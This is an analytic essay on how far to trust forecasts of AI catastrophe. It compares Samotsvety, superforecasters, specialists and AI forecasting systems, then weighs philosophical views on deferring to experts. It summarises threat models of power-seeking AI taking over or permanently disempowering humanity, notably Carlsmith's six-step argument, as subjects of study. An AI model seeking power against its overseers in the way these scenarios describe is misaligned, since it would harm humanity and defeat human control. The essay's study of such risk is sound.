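Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that began as a team on the forecasting site INFER. Misha Yagudin, one of its three founders, co-wrote the Arb review comparing forecasters with specialists. The founders later invited people with strong records, most of them from Good Judgment's public site, Good Judgment Open. A few members are superforecasters.

In September 2022, while the tournament on extreme risks was still running, eleven members of Samotsvety gave their probabilities for several outcomes. Samotsvety (2022) published the combined figures, along with separate ones for the five members who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined.

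| Event | All eleven | The five less involved in effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with goals its makers didn't intend takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| Artificial general intelligence arrives within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |

The group combined its forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the log odds of the rest. The person's 20% estimate would not be unusual in this group, although its members disagreed greatly.

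Even the least worried member gave a takeover a 3% chance, while at least half of the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13% or less. If the two questions were equivalent and the eleven members had been drawn at random from those superforecasters, the chance of all of them answering 3% or more would be at most 0.5^11, or about 1 in 2,000. So the difference almost certainly comes from the questions, from who joined, or from what the members read and said to each other, rather than from chance.

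### Wording, selection and time

Samotsvety and the tournament asked different questions. An AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, so a takeover is in one way a broader outcome than the tournament's catastrophe. Samotsvety's question also assumed that no earlier disaster would stop such AI from being built, but this assumption makes little difference. Even if the chance of such a disaster were 9%, the superforecasters' figure for a catastrophe from any cause this century, dropping the assumption would lower Samotsvety's 25% only to 0.91 × 25% ≈ 23%.

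The second row of the table compares more similar questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute told superforecasters to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, using almost the same definition as Samotsvety's question, they put the risk of extinction at 1%. Samotsvety put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 38%. An existential catastrophe can leave survivors, and Samotsvety's question set no deadline for it. These differences explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it. If half of Samotsvety's 38% was for outcomes that people survive, 19% would remain for extinction.

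Timing doesn't explain the difference either, because both conditional figures already assume that the technology arrives. Samotsvety did expect powerful AI much sooner, giving it a 32% chance within 20 years, while the superforecasters gave it 13% by 2070.

Selection clearly played a part. Samotsvety added some members through social connections, and its own post concedes that this tilted the group towards effective altruism. The published numbers allow a rough check of how much this mattered. In logarithms of odds, 25% is −1.10 and 14% is −1.82. If every forecast had counted equally, the other six members would have averaged

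(11 × −1.10 − 5 × −1.82) / 6 ≈ −0.50,

which is about 38%. (The dropped forecasts make this inexact.) So the members with a background in the movement were much more worried, but the other five were still several times as worried as the tournament's superforecasters. Five people are not many, and they had chosen to spend their free time with the other six.

Samotsvety's members had also studied the subject. Most had at least read a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI systems threaten humanity's survival, though some had skimmed it or watched a talk instead. They discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five had some technical background in AI. But there is strong evidence that good forecasters do not generally become worried once they look closely. The sceptics in the 2023 follow-up project spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk,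 probably more than most of Samotsvety's members spent on Carlsmith's report, and finished with an estimate of 0.12%. Superforecasters who reviewed the same report for Good Judgment were also much less worried than Samotsvety.

The member who ran the survey, whose own estimate was 35%, said he would defer first to individuals with good judgement who had thought about AI risk for a very long time, then to Samotsvety, then to a superforecaster aggregate. He admitted that he was biased about the last two. Such a ranking is reasonable if made before seeing the estimates. Someone who picks Samotsvety because its 25% is close to her own 20% is only relying on her own estimate again. The group's estimate does show that not every skilled forecaster would dismiss hers.

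### Risks other than AI

Superforecasters were less worried than specialists about nearly every risk in 2022. The personal blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) notes that the specialists considered an AI catastrophe 50% more likely than a nuclear one, which implies that they put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at about 8%, compared with 4% among superforecasters.

Comparing the nuclear and AI estimates gives a rough way to separate a general difference in outlook from a disagreement about AI. The specialists' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe and 5.6 times theirs for an AI catastrophe. If the factor of 2 reflects a difference in how dangerous the two groups think the world is, the remaining factor of about 2.8 is specific to AI. For extinction, however, the ratios for nuclear weapons and AI were nearly equal, so by the same reasoning almost none of the disagreement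 is specific to AI.

So a general reluctance to believe that anything could kill everyone may explain much of the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate. That reluctance might be wise. The person with the 20% estimate can check whether she shares it by estimating the probability of extinction from nuclear war. If her answer is also fifty times the superforecasters' 0.074%, or nearly 4%, her disagreement with them isn't mainly about AI.

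### The panel's risk forecasts in 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked its panel on AI about the risk of catastrophe, which it defined as in 2022. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians for both specialists and superforecasters. They can be set beside those from the tournament:

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
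|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Specialists, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

For 2100, the specialists' median is now about twice the superforecasters', down from almost six times. Nearly all of the change is in the specialists' median, because the superforecasters' barely moved. But specialists' estimates also depend on which specialists are asked, so the drop doesn't mean that specialists became less worried. The panel is a different and broader group than the tournament's specialists, many of whom had ties to effective altruism.

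The superforecasters raised their estimate of the risk by 2030 tenfold between 2022 and 2026, even though less time remained. If the risk is spread evenly over the years left, their yearly estimate was about 18 times as high in 2026 as in 2022. The increase fits with what they had learned about the speed of AI progress, but their estimate for the century barely changed.

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than specialists about smaller AI disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median specialist gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Superforecasters seem to find serious AI accidents plausible but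 to doubt that one would grow to kill 800 million people. Some participants wrote that smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one happened.

### How much the speed of progress matters

The Institute also asked for the risk under different assumptions about AI by 2030. In its slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The specialists' medians were:

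| AI catastrophe by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This makes it possible to work out how far someone who trusts the specialists on danger should move after learning that AI is progressing faster than expected. Suppose progress can only be slow or rapid, and *r* is the chance that it is rapid. The risk by 2100 is then

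*r* × 10% + (1 − *r*) × 2%.

If *r* rises from a quarter to three quarters, the risk estimate only doubles, from 4% to 8%. Several years of surprising benchmark results might justify a change of opinion about AI progress that large. Complete certainty that progress will be rapid gives an estimate of 10%.

The calculation leaves out the panel's moderate scenario. The 2% and the 10% are also medians that may come from different people, so possibly no specialist holds both views. And anyone who becomes more confident that progress will be rapid may, for the same reasons, come to think it more dangerous than the median specialist does.

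The result holds when the moderate scenario is included. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives the panel's 2025 figures as 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. With these weights, the specialists' overall 5% implies a risk of about 4.4% if progress is moderate, between the risks for slow and rapid progress, as expected. The weights are uncertain, because the Institute had asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario and at first presented the answers as probabilities. Someone who is 90% sure of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of the panel to choose rapid. The Institute revised its report after readers pointed out the mistake.

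Insider.gr reports that both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress, which would put the superforecasters at about 5% for a catastrophe by 2100. In 2022 their extinction estimate was 18% of their catastrophe estimate. If that share still holds, they would put extinction at about 0.9% in a world of rapid progress, close to the 1% they gave in 2022 when told to assume artificial general intelligence. To close the gap, the person with the 20% estimate would have to change the superforecasters' minds about what happens after rapid progress, not just persuade them that AI is moving fast.

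### AI systems reach the superforecasters' level

Since 2026, some AI systems have also had good forecasting records. The Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. Dataset questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and are more often about one-off events.

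In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like theirs 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models.

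AI systems also did well in Metaculus's seasonal cups, which use live questions. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring cup. An AI developed by Jeffrey Liang won the summer cup in September. The Hindustan Times reports that he had spent less than 150 hours on it and beaten four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, attributes the AI systems' success mainly to how much research they can do. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board, and it can do in half an hour what would take the newsletter's author a week. By November, Astral Codex Ten was reporting that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

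### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, one of the AI startups, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The startups have an equally strong interest in the opposite answer, and Good Judgment's arguments deserve to be judged on their merits.

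Its best objection is that the superforecasters were at a disadvantage. ForecastBench collected their answers once, in July 2024, from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas teamwork and frequent updating had helped superforecasters in the IARPA tournament. The AI systems now answer different questions, and the Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. The Institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 answers age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

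Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price for each market question, and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the entrants in August and found that, of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had scored worse than they would have by repeating the price. None had clearly beaten it after he allowed for the number of entrants. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, so any criticism of the AI systems for failing to beat the market also applies to the human forecasters on this benchmark.

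The company's example of humans forecasting better than AI is weaker. It cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters gave the cut a 100% chance, while the market forecast was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but a market forecast of 92% has a Brier score of only 0.0064, which left them almost no room to improve on it.

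Some other claims that AI matches superforecasters come from tests on questions that had already resolved, so the model may have seen the answers in its training data or in a search result. In one such test, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108 and superforecasters had 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concluded that nobody had yet ruled out leaked answers or luck as the explanation for parity.

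The summer cup avoids most of these problems because its questions were still open and everyone could update their forecasts, but its human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that top professionals still led the best AI systems by about 36 points to 31 and would lose that lead within about six months. Good Judgment's objections may change the estimate of when machines caught up, but they give little reason to think humans will stay ahead on short-range questions.

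### The machines' estimates of AI risk

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast disasters every week. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' median forecasts on 10 September put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last figure is about five times the panel superforecasters' 2.4% and almost the same as the specialists' 2022 estimate.

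For 2050, the lowest of the four forecasts was 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so at least three of the models must have given 4.5% or more. But the median isn't very stable. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the dashboard soon afterwards showed less than 5% for 2050. A shift that large within weeks, in a forecast covering the next 25 years, may reflect noise in the models more than news.

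These four forecasts should not count as independent evidence for worry. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers. It can find the 2022 tournament, surveys of AI researchers and years of argument about both, and its training data probably contained much of the same material. Averaging the models' forecasts with the human forecasts may therefore count the human forecasts twice.

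In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and sets no deadline. The models gave similar answers, with a median of 10% and nine in ten between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle nine-tenths ranged from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect what people have written and the choices developers made in training.

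A formula shows how little such agreement is worth. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Suppose *ρ* is 0.8. Four models are then worth about 1.2 independent ones, and 241 models are worth 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for questions about extinction, but there are signs that it is high. Astral Codex Ten notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters alike gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

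But the models are not just repeating the latest human numbers. The dashboard's 6% for 2050 is three times the panel specialists' 2%, which was already public. Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for a typical expensive one. More capable models might reason better about the danger, or they might have absorbed more writing by people worried about it, and Kauk's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

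Astral Codex Ten's conversations with staff at the Institute give some reason to doubt the reasoning. When someone asks a model to forecast assuming very rapid AI progress, it raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would follow. About a year earlier, the Institute tested models on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy, and they did much worse than on ordinary questions. An estimate of AI risk by 2100 depends on a chain of such conditions.

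The doubt about long-range skill applies to machines as much as to people. The summer cup lasted only four months, so it couldn't test forecasts over years. Developers can repeatedly run a model on old questions and use the results to improve it, which no human can do, but only with questions whose answers are known. A human forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, told the Hindustan Times that he thought people were still better at forecasting over periods of years, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

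AI forecasts weaken one argument for the superforecasters' low numbers, that people who are accurate about the next few months give low estimates of extreme risk this century. Superforecasters and leading AI systems now have similar short-range accuracy, yet the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2.4% on the superforecaster panel and 12.3% on the AI dashboard. The comparison is imperfect because the dashboard uses general models, while the systems that reached parity in July were mostly specialised. But if two kinds of forecaster can be about equally accurate on short-range questions and still differ fivefold about 2100, short-range accuracy can't determine the long-range estimate.

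## When is someone's track record a reason to adopt their estimate?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Good Judgment later had superforecasters review his report, and they put the chance at 1%. They had good track records and had read his arguments, yet he moved his estimate only somewhat toward theirs. Whether he should have moved it further depends on what a track record is evidence of.

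### Carlsmith and his reviewers

Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, divided the danger into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and the superforecasters did the same.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science and strategy | 65% | 80% |
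| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks worth using | 40% | 58% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to it | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
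| **Product of the six** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

(The superforecasters' median for all six steps together was 1%. Medians for separate steps need not multiply to the median for the whole.)

The superforecasters gave the first three steps a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but gave the last three 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So they expected powerful AI and thought it would be hard to make safe, but they doubted that its failures would escalate.

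The FTX Future Fund started the review in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over with a $231,000 contract after FTX collapsed. The reviewers worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. By then the real gap between their estimate and Carlsmith's was at least tenfold, because he had raised his to more than 10% a year earlier.

In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) gives three main reasons for not moving his estimate further. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him. He was unsure how far to trust bare numbers on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a record. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He adds that the sixth step is largely a question of ethics, on which he saw little reason to defer to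 forecasters.

His first reason is weaker than it looks, as he partly concedes. Both sides mostly considered the same things but disagreed about how much weight each deserved. Good forecasters may have their biggest advantage in judging those weights, and that judgment is hard to put into a written review.

He also accepts a rule of consistency. If a high number from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, a low one has to make him less worried. Suppose he started at 10%, expected with 80% confidence that they would come out below him, and would have gone up to 15% if they hadn't. Then their low answer should take him to 8.75%, because

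0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 8.75% = 10%.

Someone who expected the disagreement can reasonably change his estimate only a little. But if a high answer from the superforecasters would have raised it to 30%, their low answer should lower it to 5%. Likewise, if a superforecaster median of 40% would have alarmed the person with the 20% estimate, she can't dismiss a median of 0.4%.

The reviewers' other answers seem hard to reconcile with their 1%. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it arrived by then, it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, which is compatible with the 1% if more than half of that risk falls after 2070. It is harder to explain why the reviewers gave 80% to the AI in Carlsmith's first step and only 40% to artificial general intelligence. Carlsmith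 notes that the definitions differ, but he leaves open whether they differ by that much. The superforecasters from the 2022 tournament had put artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 13%. Anyone who wants to adopt "the superforecasters' view" therefore has to specify which group of superforecasters and which question they mean.

### What it means to treat someone as an expert

Philosophers give this idea an exact form. To treat someone as an expert on a claim *A* is to adopt her probability on learning it, whatever it turns out to be:

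P(*A* | the expert's probability for *A* is *x*) = *x*.

Treating superforecasters as experts means being willing to adopt their estimate whatever it turns out to be. Someone who would accept 0.4% from them but would have ignored 60% is only looking for agreement with her own view.

Ned Hall distinguishes two ways of earning this treatment. A "database expert" has more evidence, like a neighbour who has just checked the train times. An "analyst expert" may have no more evidence than anyone else but judges better what it supports, like a radiologist looking at the same scan as the patient. The distinction matters when the listener knows something that the expert doesn't. With an analyst expert, the number to adopt is the one she would give if she had the listener's evidence *E* as well:

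P(*A* | *E*, and the expert's probability for *A* given *E* is *x*) = *x*.

Superforecasters are mostly analyst experts. Satopää and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of their advantage over untrained people came from having more information. So the person with the 20% estimate should care less about what superforecasters said in 2022 than about what they would say after reading what she has read. Some evidence comes from Carlsmith's reviewers, who read one of the most careful statements of the case for worry and said 1%, and from the sceptics in the 2023 project, who heard that case at length and stayed near 0.1%. Unless she has arguments that neither group saw, she can't easily claim that they would agree with her if they knew what she knows. She can still doubt that people who weigh evidence well about elections also weigh it well about AI.

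### Replacing one's own reasons, or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. One argument for this view appeals to accuracy. Suppose an authority is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a layperson about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the authority is right on 27% of the questions, and only the layperson on 7%, so when they disagree, the authority is right about four times in five. A layperson who overrules the authority whenever she feels strongly will do worse than one who never does, unless her strong feelings tend to coincide with the disagreements in which she is right.

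Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has put her own reasons aside has no way to notice when an authority says something absurd or wicked. She would treat experts as advisers. Their opinion is evidence, often very strong, but the listener weighs it with everything else she knows.

On Zagzebski's view, the person with the 20% estimate might have to replace it with the superforecasters' 0.4%. But that makes sense only if the person has good grounds to think that following the superforecasters will bring them closer to the truth on this subject than thinking for themselves. In the example, those grounds were the 90% and 70% figures, which come from questions with known answers. Nobody has such figures for human extinction, so even someone who agrees with Zagzebski about doctors can reasonably treat superforecasters as advisers on AI, which is roughly what Carlsmith did.

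### Judging an adviser without assuming one is right

How much weight an adviser's opinion deserves depends on how reliable the adviser is. David Christensen argues that the listener must judge that reliability without using the reasoning in dispute. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. The friend who got $43 can't use her own calculation to conclude that the other is bad at sums tonight. If that were allowed, anyone could dismiss every critic by assuming their own view is right.

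By this standard, the person with the 20% estimate can't count it against the superforecasters that they failed to see that advanced AI would be like a new species, because that is part of what they disagree about. She can count their wrong forecasts about AI benchmarks against them, since both sides accept that those were wrong. The superforecasters can point out that many specialists belong to the same movement, but they can't argue that anyone who expects extinction must be gullible.

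Thomas Kelly argues that the original evidence still counts after a disagreement. If the evidence supports 20%, and one person says 20% while another says 80%, splitting the difference moves both to 50% and gives good and bad reasoning equal credit. The person who read the evidence correctly has reason to stay closer to 20%.

Kelly is surely right that averaging bad reasoning doesn't make it good. But both parties feel that they read the evidence correctly. A calculator can settle a dispute over a restaurant bill, but on AI risk, the person and the superforecasters each have only their own sense of having weighed the evidence well. The person may also have no independent reason to think the superforecasters biased. The Philosopher reports Nathan Ballantyne's argument that people often lack such a reason when they suspect their opponents of bias, and that the suspicion may just as easily come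 from blindness to their own biases.

### Lewis's outsider

Gregory Lewis makes the boldest case for deferring in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He thinks people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other person equally well placed to judge. He imagines Adam, who is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who has the same evidence, is just as good with trees, and is 40% sure. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, should split the difference and say 60%. Over ten thousand such trees, he would do better that way than by always siding with Adam. Adam has no better reason than Oliver to favour Adam's estimate, so he should say 60% too.

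To an outsider like Oliver, the person with the 20% estimate is one more reader of the arguments. She might say that the superforecasters have a poor record on AI, but Lewis would ask how hers is better. Discrediting them also wouldn't make hers the estimate to adopt, because the next best group would take their place, and that group is the specialists, who said 3% in 2022. She might instead say that she has seen an argument others have missed. Lewis suggests publishing it and seeing whether well-informed people change their estimates, since most people who think they have such an argument are mistaken. Carlsmith's review was such a test, and the result was discouraging for him.

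Lewis's method would move the person's estimate well below 20%, but not necessarily to 0.4%. He mentions being a superforecaster as one reason to rank someone above oneself, but he thinks subject expertise is a more common reason. His rule of thumb is to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Here the two candidate groups' estimates differed eightfold.

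Deferring also hurts the group, because if everyone defers, nobody finds the experts' mistakes. A commenter simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn, each mixing her own observation with the average so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer, and beyond about 78% deference, even the individual guesses generally got worse. The exact figure depends on his assumptions.

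Few philosophers who work on disagreement accept a view as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and drop it. Lewis has no neat answer to this objection, but he exempts modesty itself from the rule and points out that many other theories also have problems when applied to themselves.

### Yudkowsky and Larsen against deferring

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people who did most to spread concern about AI, wrote *Inadequate Equilibria* against this sort of modesty. He thinks that how far to trust a consensus depends on the incentives behind it. Traders can profit by correcting mispriced shares, so an amateur shouldn't expect to beat the market. Where nobody gains by being right, a careful outsider can sometimes do better than the experts. The book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* (Yudkowsky 2017), rejects both modesty and immodesty as rules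 of thumb, because people who use them to fix a real fault tend to overcorrect.

Unlike traders setting share prices, participants in the 2022 tournament had no money depending on the accuracy of their own estimates of extinction risk by 2100. Neither the specialists nor the person with the 20% estimate had that incentive, so Yudkowsky's test gives her a reason to trust everyone's estimate less, including her own.

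In the comments on his essay, Lewis replies that Yudkowsky's argument requires both that experts go badly wrong fairly often and that outsiders can tell when. Lewis doubts the second claim. He credits Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, on AI, and little else. In his experience, even the best contrarians are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not, which makes their record a good reason to look into their ideas but a poor reason to believe them.

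Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says that superforecasters' views on AI risk should cause basically no update to one's own estimate. He would defer to someone who has a visible track record in the same domain, comes from a field that selects strongly for being right, such as mathematics, makes arguments that keep proving correct, or is honest and much smarter than he is. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They underestimated benchmark progress, and the ones he has met were reasonable but didn't know much about the technology.

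One critic answered that the effects of AI depend on regulation and on how quickly businesses adopt it, as well as on the technology, and that nobody has a track record in all three. He also made Christensen's complaint, that Larsen's reasoning was partly circular because Larsen was using his own view of AI to decide whose arguments were good. Larsen replied, much as Kelly did, that hearing someone argue correctly is a proper reason to trust them, and that he can only use his own judgment to decide whether an argument is correct.

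Larsen's best point is the one about benchmarks, because anyone can check it. But it doesn't support "basically no update", because the superforecasters' misses concerned the speed of progress, not its danger. His position also implies that he would barely update if superforecasters had put extinction at 50%, which is hard to believe.

A forecaster who broadly agrees with Larsen places questions on a spectrum from geopolitics, where superforecasters have shown their skill, to chess, where nobody would ask them for the best move. He is very unsure where long-range questions about AI fall on it.

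Eli Lifland, the Samotsvety member who ranked superforecasters third, names Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra among the people he would trust most. He tentatively ranked AI specialists with good judgement who haven't spent long on forecasting this risk fourth. He gives little weight to Metaculus, where he guesses that fewer than 20% of those forecasting on AI have done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He gives equally little to surveys of AI researchers, most of whom don't see such forecasting as their job. He ranks people mainly by how much time they have spent on the question, and since people who choose to work on AI risk tend to be more worried about it, his ranking partly favours those who are more worried.

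### The same test for the worried

If superforecasters have to show a relevant track record, so do people who predict catastrophe. In 2022, Yudkowsky was writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that readers should give his estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

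Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he thought a few programmers with little computing power might suddenly produce an AI able to take over the world, but progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel acknowledges that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky.

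After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, but he still held that Yudkowsky had a pattern of dramatic and overconfident predictions. One AI safety researcher objected that anyone who contributes to a new field will have a mixed track record. People who never make bold claims have no misses for a critic to collect. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that readers should correct for this and still give the general direction of his views more weight than almost anyone else's.

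The objection is fair, and a list of misses chosen by a critic proves little. But Garfinkel seems right to answer that originality and good calibration are different things. Yudkowsky saw the problem early, which is an excellent reason to read his arguments but does little to support his estimate. Someone may even see a problem early because he becomes certain too quickly.

The person with the 20% estimate should ask how much of it is her own. If she picked up part of it from people who say 50% or 99%, she has already deferred to people with far fewer scored forecasts than the superforecasters have.

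### Is any of these numbers good enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the whole debate over whether to accept an estimate of 0.4%, 3% or 20% is a mistake. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished October 2026), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

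A forecaster can estimate the risk of extinction by AI in three ways. She can count similar past cases, but none is similar enough. She can calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers know how the frequency of impacts varies with size, so they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to a huge one. No theory does the same for AI. Or she can offer her own judgement and point to her track record, but critics argue that no record can show skill at judging so rare an event.

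For this last step they compare two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that a scorekeeper would need about a hundred million forecasts with logarithmic scoring, or a trillion with Brier scores, to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would get the better score. Much of this comes from giving the two forecasters different questions, because luck in the questions then hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Their point still holds, because that is far more than anyone answers in a lifetime.

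Narayanan and Kapoor note that estimates varied widely within each group in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. If forced to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would lean towards the superforecasters, because they think forecasters generally beat specialists. The Arb review found thinner evidence for this than they suggest.

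Their conclusion is about governments. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could accept, and that "a forecaster with a good record feels that it is 3%" is not one. They think governments should reject limits on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, replied that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and policies should also work if the risk is high. This seems right, because the essay gives good grounds for distrusting the numbers but doesn't show that doing without restrictions is the safe default.

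Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, offers a different defense of probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that numbers let people see who keeps being right about AI progress, which vague warnings don't, and that they can be used alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this for milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, explains why it is hard to extend this reasoning to extinction. Deaths from terrorism are common enough to give a trend line, but there have been far fewer deaths from AI, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear. The weekly dashboard from Tetlock and his colleagues is meant to help with this problem. As Harford points out, it also covers much smaller AI disasters, which people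 can observe and may be able to learn from about the larger ones.

Even an accurate probability can mislead someone who doesn't check the assumptions behind it. Another reader of the essay gave the example of an asteroid that everyone is sure engineers would deflect. The chance of extinction is close to zero, but someone still needs to prepare. A commenter on the writer Richard Hanania's newsletter made the same point about AI. Some forecasters may give low probabilities because they expect governments to ban or curb the technology, and those probabilities are then no argument against doing so. Before the person with the 20% estimate adopts 0.4% as a reason not to work on AI safety, she should find out whether the forecasters assumed that people like her would do that work.

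Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may still be useful to private decision makers. A government can decline to act on a number it can't justify to its citizens, but a person choosing a career has to decide and doesn't owe the public a justification.

### When a record carries over

When a local weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, nearly everyone adopts her number without asking for reasons. She has made the same kind of forecast thousands of times and learned the result within a day. Rain is common enough for her mistakes to show, and she already knows anything her listeners could learn by looking out the window. If she gives a 1% chance that a flood will destroy the town by 2100, her record is a much weaker reason to adopt her estimate. The subject is roughly the same, but nobody has a track record of forecasting events so distant or so rare, and a listener who has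 inspected the dam may know something she doesn't.

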